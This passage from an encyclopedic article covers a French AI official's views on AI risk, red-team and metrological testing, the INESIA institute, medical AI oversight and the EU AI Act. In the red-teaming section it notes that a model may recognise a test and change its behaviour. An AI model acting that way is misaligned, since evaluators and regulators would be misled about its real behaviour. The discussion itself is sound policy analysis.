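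Avrin's part in preparing Osez l'IA is poorly documented. The government's presentation has forewords by the prime minister, the economy minister and Chappaz, and does not name him. It uses three examples from the *IA au service de l'efficience* call, including a waste-sorting system that handles 45,000 tonnes a year. According to the Cour des comptes, the impetus for that call came from the national coordinator's office. His office therefore supplied some of the plan's material, but there is no evidence that he drafted the plan or chose its targets. His office had doubted that subsidised diagnoses could work on a large scale, and their return suggests that the government did not follow its advice on everything.

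## What Avrin said about AI risk, testing and regulation

Almost everything on record about Avrin's opinion of AI risk comes from the Ville de Paris hearing of 28 May 2024. He told a city councillor, councillors' staff and officials that AI would not spread widely through the economy unless people trusted it, and that trust required good ways to test it. He then criticised British and American warnings about AI, and the EU's use of them.

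The transcript contains errors in technical terms. In it, Avrin calls the British approach to testing "rectiligne" (straight) and compares it to "open testing" in cybersecurity. He probably said "red teaming" (testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm) and "pentesting" (trying to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses). In the transcript he also calls "MISCC" the best American organisation for evaluating AI, but he probably meant NIST, the US standards institute. These readings are inferences, but they fit the explanations he gave.

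### The argument about existential risk

An existential risk from AI is a risk that it could wipe out humanity or permanently take away people's control over their future. Avrin thought that others were exaggerating this risk. His argument went as follows:

1. The warnings come from the English-speaking countries.
2. The people behind them want to stop the spread of open-source models, which anyone can download and run.
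3. Without open-source competition, they would keep control of the technology and all the profits from selling it.
4. They therefore have a reason to exaggerate the risk.

Nobody at the hearing disagreed. Asma Mhalla, the other speaker, also described existential risk as a Silicon Valley narrative that helped companies raise money.

The first step is only partly true. At the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, France and China both signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to give such warnings, was born in Paris and teaches at the French-speaking Université de Montréal. Pajot (2024), in a study for the French research institute Ifri, traces the competing stories about AI to governments, international organisations, NGOs and technology leaders, among others.

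Avrin's claim about motives fits some companies better than others. OpenAI sells access to closed models and could gain from restrictions on open ones. But Meta, also an American company, was releasing its models for others to download. Yann LeCun, its French chief AI scientist at the time, had already accused rival companies of using fear of AI to lobby for rules that would hurt open models. Avrin's explanation was therefore common in the United States too, but it does not fit researchers such as Bengio, or Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

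Avrin's argument is a reason to distrust some of the people who warn about AI risk, but it does not show that the risk is small, because a company that profits from a warning may still be right. A commercial motive is a good reason to check the evidence, but Avrin did not discuss any evidence about what future systems might be able to do or whether their developers could control them.

Similar views were common in French institutions. In late 2024, the French parliament's technology office wrote, in a summary published by the Sénat, that AI was feeding irrational anxieties as well as excessive expectations. Critics of such views in France include the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a non-profit that wants governments to agree on limits for dangerous AI, and the campaign group Pause IA, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems.

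Avrin did take part in international work on these risks. *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (Bengio, 2025) lists him as France's member of an expert advisory group nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The report grew out of the British summit that Avrin had criticised. It describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely a loss of control is, so his membership does not show that he had changed his mind.

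Events in 2026 have weakened his argument. In April, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, in *IA et cybersécurité* (2026), described French reactions to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software security flaws, as ranging from panic to denial. By September, heads of AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown in the race they were leading, as Marguerite Brac de La Perrière noted in DSIH's *Le Règlement IA est-il à la hauteur des risques dénoncés*. Such calls are harder to explain as a way of keeping all the profits, although a slowdown could protect the leading companies from newcomers. Mythos shows that AI already has dangerous abilities, but it does not settle whether AI could cause human extinction.

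### Disinformation as the immediate danger

Avrin said that generative AI helping people build chemical weapons was perhaps not the most immediate risk, but that disinformation was already happening everywhere. He wanted to give the public tools to recognise AI-generated content, find good ways to watermark it (hide a signal in it that software can detect) and develop ways to evaluate the most advanced models.

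He also thought AI could improve democratic debate. Officials had tried to use it to summarise contributions to the *grand débat*, the national consultation of 2019, but the technology was not good enough. Avrin imagined AI summarising a debate while it was still under way, so that the whole population could take part. He planned "AI cafés" around the country where people could try the technology and discuss it.

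Mhalla was more cautious. She said that propaganda was much older than AI, and that AI made it easier to produce and target but had not created the public's underlying discontent. If she is right, watermarking can solve only a small part of the problem. It does not help against misleading material written by people, or against developers who leave the signal out.

Avrin ranked the risks by how soon they would arrive, so his ranking gives little indication of how much harm each could do. The Cour des comptes later listed disinformation alongside fraud, cyberattacks and the use of AI to make new nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons.

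### Measurement and red teaming

Avrin distinguished two ways of testing AI, metrological evaluation and red teaming. In metrological evaluation, the tester fixes the data, the procedure and the measure of success in advance, so that another laboratory can repeat the test and get the same result. For example, the tester could count the errors a speech recognition system makes on a set of recordings. In red teaming, as Avrin described it, a tester might spend five days trying to get a system to produce a computer virus.

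He preferred measurement but thought red teaming was useful for finding the limits of a system. Each method partly makes up for a weakness in the other. A fixed test finds only the kinds of failure its designers thought of, which is a serious problem with language models because users can ask them anything. A red team can find unexpected failures, but if it fails to produce a virus in five days, another team might still succeed in ten.

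A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which the journal Le Grand Continent lists among the concerns of AI safety. Repeating the test does not help, because a second laboratory may get the same misleading result. The problem can also affect red teaming, but a standard test is probably easier for a model to recognise.

Avrin's preference reflected his earlier career. According to the OECD's *International Conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills*, his job at the LNE was to define test procedures, measures and test environments, including databases, simulators and physical test benches. He also led international groups trying to develop a common science of measurement for AI.

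This background helps explain his irritation with the British summit. He said the UK had behaved almost as though it had invented AI evaluation, when Europe had been working on it for years. He thought the British initiative had a lot to do with politics and marketing, but found much of the work interesting. He said Europeans had developed their tools rigorously, even if they did not mention existential risk every time they spoke in public.

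His main French example was the LNE, which had created its AI evaluation department in 2008 and, he said, had since evaluated 1,500 systems. He ranked it second in the world, after NIST and ahead of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, but gave no basis for the ranking. He had run the department himself until his appointment. LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics. The number of systems may be lower, since one system can go through several evaluations.

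The British were also trying to test something different. The Institut Montaigne's *Pour une autorité française de l'IA* explains that the UK and the United States concentrated on the national security risks of the few most capable models, without imposing rules on them beforehand. Long experience testing robots and translation software does not show that a laboratory can tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Avrin was right that Europe had an older tradition of testing AI, but the UK had a state body for testing the most advanced models more than a year before France did.

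### European test facilities and the AI challenge

Avrin also cited the EU's network of testing and experimentation facilities, which he said had a budget of €300 million from the EU and its member states. He described four consortia with more than 60 partners, including most of the organisations that certify products or write standards. Developers can use the facilities to test their systems and check that they comply with regulations, and start-ups can do so for free.

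The four facilities cover health, agriculture and food, smart cities, and manufacturing, and a fifth covers chips for embedded AI. According to the Cour des comptes, France took part in the winning bid for all five. The state budgeted €7.4 million for the first four and had paid €5.8 million of it by mid-2025, unusually fast for the second phase. France also coordinates TestAI, the only project preparing the EU's future testing centres for the AI Act.

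These facilities support Avrin's claim that Europe had invested seriously in testing. They address the British concern much less, because they mainly test products for particular industries rather than the most powerful general-purpose models.

He also announced an international challenge that he called the Olympic Games of AI. The world's best teams would enter their systems in evaluations over several years. France would keep control of the measures and procedures so that they reflected French and European values, not values imposed by outsiders. The results would also show French companies how strong their competitors were and help them catch up.

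The choice of measures matters because a test made up mainly of English questions will favour different models from one in French. But the two aims could conflict, since foreign teams have less reason to enter a competition whose organiser also wants to help their rivals. To attract them, France would probably have to share control of the rules or let an independent body set them.

Smaller French projects have had some success in setting standards. The French standards organisation Afnor produced a reference method for frugal AI, which in 2025 was on its way to becoming an international standard. Avrin had argued that AI should not spread without anyone measuring its environmental impact, and that systems using less energy would be cheaper and easier to export. The state's digital directorate also opened Compar:IA, a website where people compare language models in French. In 2025 it had more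 than a thousand visits a day, and large model developers had started to use it.

### From an expert centre to INESIA

At the hearing, Avrin said France would set up a centre of expertise for evaluating advanced AI, probably linked to a very powerful public supercomputer planned for 2026. Eight months later, on 31 January 2025, Clara Chappaz inaugurated INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. The institute appears to be the successor to that plan.

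The institute brings together four existing organisations:

- Anssi, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria;
- the LNE;
- PEReN, a state unit that provides technical expertise for regulating digital companies.

The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, the SGDSN, and the DGE jointly lead INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. According to LNE, its missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of models, make advanced models secure and support regulation. Its members combine the two approaches Avrin had described, as LNE contributes measurement and Anssi contributes experience of attacks on computer systems. It is unclear how much he influenced the choice of members, though the DGE was his own directorate.

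The government avoided setting up another agency by not making INESIA a separate legal entity, but the institute therefore has to rely on its members to employ staff and sign contracts. The Cour des comptes found that by 30 June 2025 the state had not chosen an organisation to distribute the institute's €36 million. The members could still use their own staff and budgets, but Avrin left before the institute received its dedicated funding. The auditors wanted the government to speed up the institute's creation to increase companies' confidence in AI.

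Their link between testing and confidence is plausible, but trust is not the only factor in whether people use AI. In a survey the auditors cite, 64 per cent of French respondents had negative feelings about AI, compared with 54 per cent in Germany and 50 per cent in Italy. French companies have nevertheless adopted AI quickly. Independent testing is likely to matter more for uses where a mistake could injure someone than for tasks like drafting emails.

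In 2026, Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI safety and reliability, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). Macron invited researchers and companies to a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée on 9 November that year, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

On 7 December, Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) described France as far behind the United States and China in building models and trying to gain influence through AI safety instead. France was promoting the expertise of its national institute, evidently INESIA, which had published new work that day. Avrin had accused the UK of using AI safety for political ends in much the same way.

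### Medical AI and human oversight

Mhalla had told the hearing that armies could not keep permanent human control over AI because war now moved too fast. Avrin replied with the example of a medical system that finds a cancer or a fracture on an image and then asks a radiologist to confirm it. He said EU rules require the assessment to ignore the radiologist, so the system must perform well enough to work alone. He found this reassuring because people would question AI less and less as it improved.

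Avrin overstated the rule, although he knew the field from advising France's health authority while at the LNE. The EU's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to show that a device is safe and performs as intended when its intended users operate it under normal conditions. A manufacturer that sells a system as an aid for radiologists has to show that it works as an aid, but doesn't have to prove that it could replace them.

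He was partly right. Manufacturers commonly measure the software's accuracy on its own, and they cannot rely solely on a doctor to catch its errors. The regulation requires them to reduce risks through safe design before using warnings and training, and to account for mistakes that users may make. But this means studying how people use the device, not assuming that there is no user.

The EU AI Act differs even more from Avrin's description. It classes AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, overriding its output and stopping it. The article also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A separate article requires accuracy and robustness, so a good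 test score does not remove the need for oversight.

Avrin also mentioned studies in which GPT-4 made better diagnoses alone than with a doctor, though he advised caution and did not name the studies. If the result holds in hospitals, a doctor who only approves each diagnosis may do more harm than good. That would be a reason to change the doctor's role, for example by having the doctor examine the patient or the image before seeing the system's answer. The result is not enough to show that hospitals can do without a doctor in cases the system was not built for.

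Other French work on the subject emphasizes human control more. In *Révolution des technologies de l'intelligence artificielle à l'horizon 2035*, Barichella (2026) makes keeping a human in the loop the central aim of regulation.

### Imported arguments and the EU AI Act

Avrin thought that supporters of strict AI rules were unknowingly spreading the American influence they meant to resist. He said they wrote extremely tough rules into the AI Act to keep American models out of Europe, but justified the rules with arguments taken from the Americans.

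This cannot explain most of the Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, well before ChatGPT and the British summit, and based it largely on the EU's existing approach to product safety. The strictest rules depend on what a system is for, such as recruitment or medical diagnosis, and apply to European and American suppliers alike.

Avrin's explanation is more plausible for the rules on general-purpose models, which the EU added later. These include extra duties for models powerful enough to pose "systemic risks", and negotiators worked on them while governments were discussing the dangers of advanced AI. Even so, the Act exempts open-source models from some of its requirements unless they pose such a risk, which is strange if the imported arguments were meant to suppress open-source AI.

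His position was close to his government's. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. EU governments gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024, a week before the hearing.

Avrin said the right European rules were essential to keep AI under control. He described the conformity assessments, the checks that products must pass before sale, as a large project. France still had to organise the independent bodies that would carry out many of these checks and the authorities that would monitor products on the market. He said this work was under way and that France was not behind other member states.

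The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The version that governments approved that year set these dates:

- 2 February 2025 for bans on certain uses of AI;
- 2 August 2025 for the rules on general-purpose models;
- 2 August 2026 for most other rules, including those for high-risk uses such as recruitment;
- 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in products that already need an independent check, such as many medical devices.

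In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 at the latest, and those for products to August 2028. The same month, the Cour des comptes reported that AI companies were still wary of the Act, partly because it added to data protection law and industry-specific rules. A delay would give companies and testing laboratories more time to prepare, but patients and other users would wait longer for the protections in Article 14.
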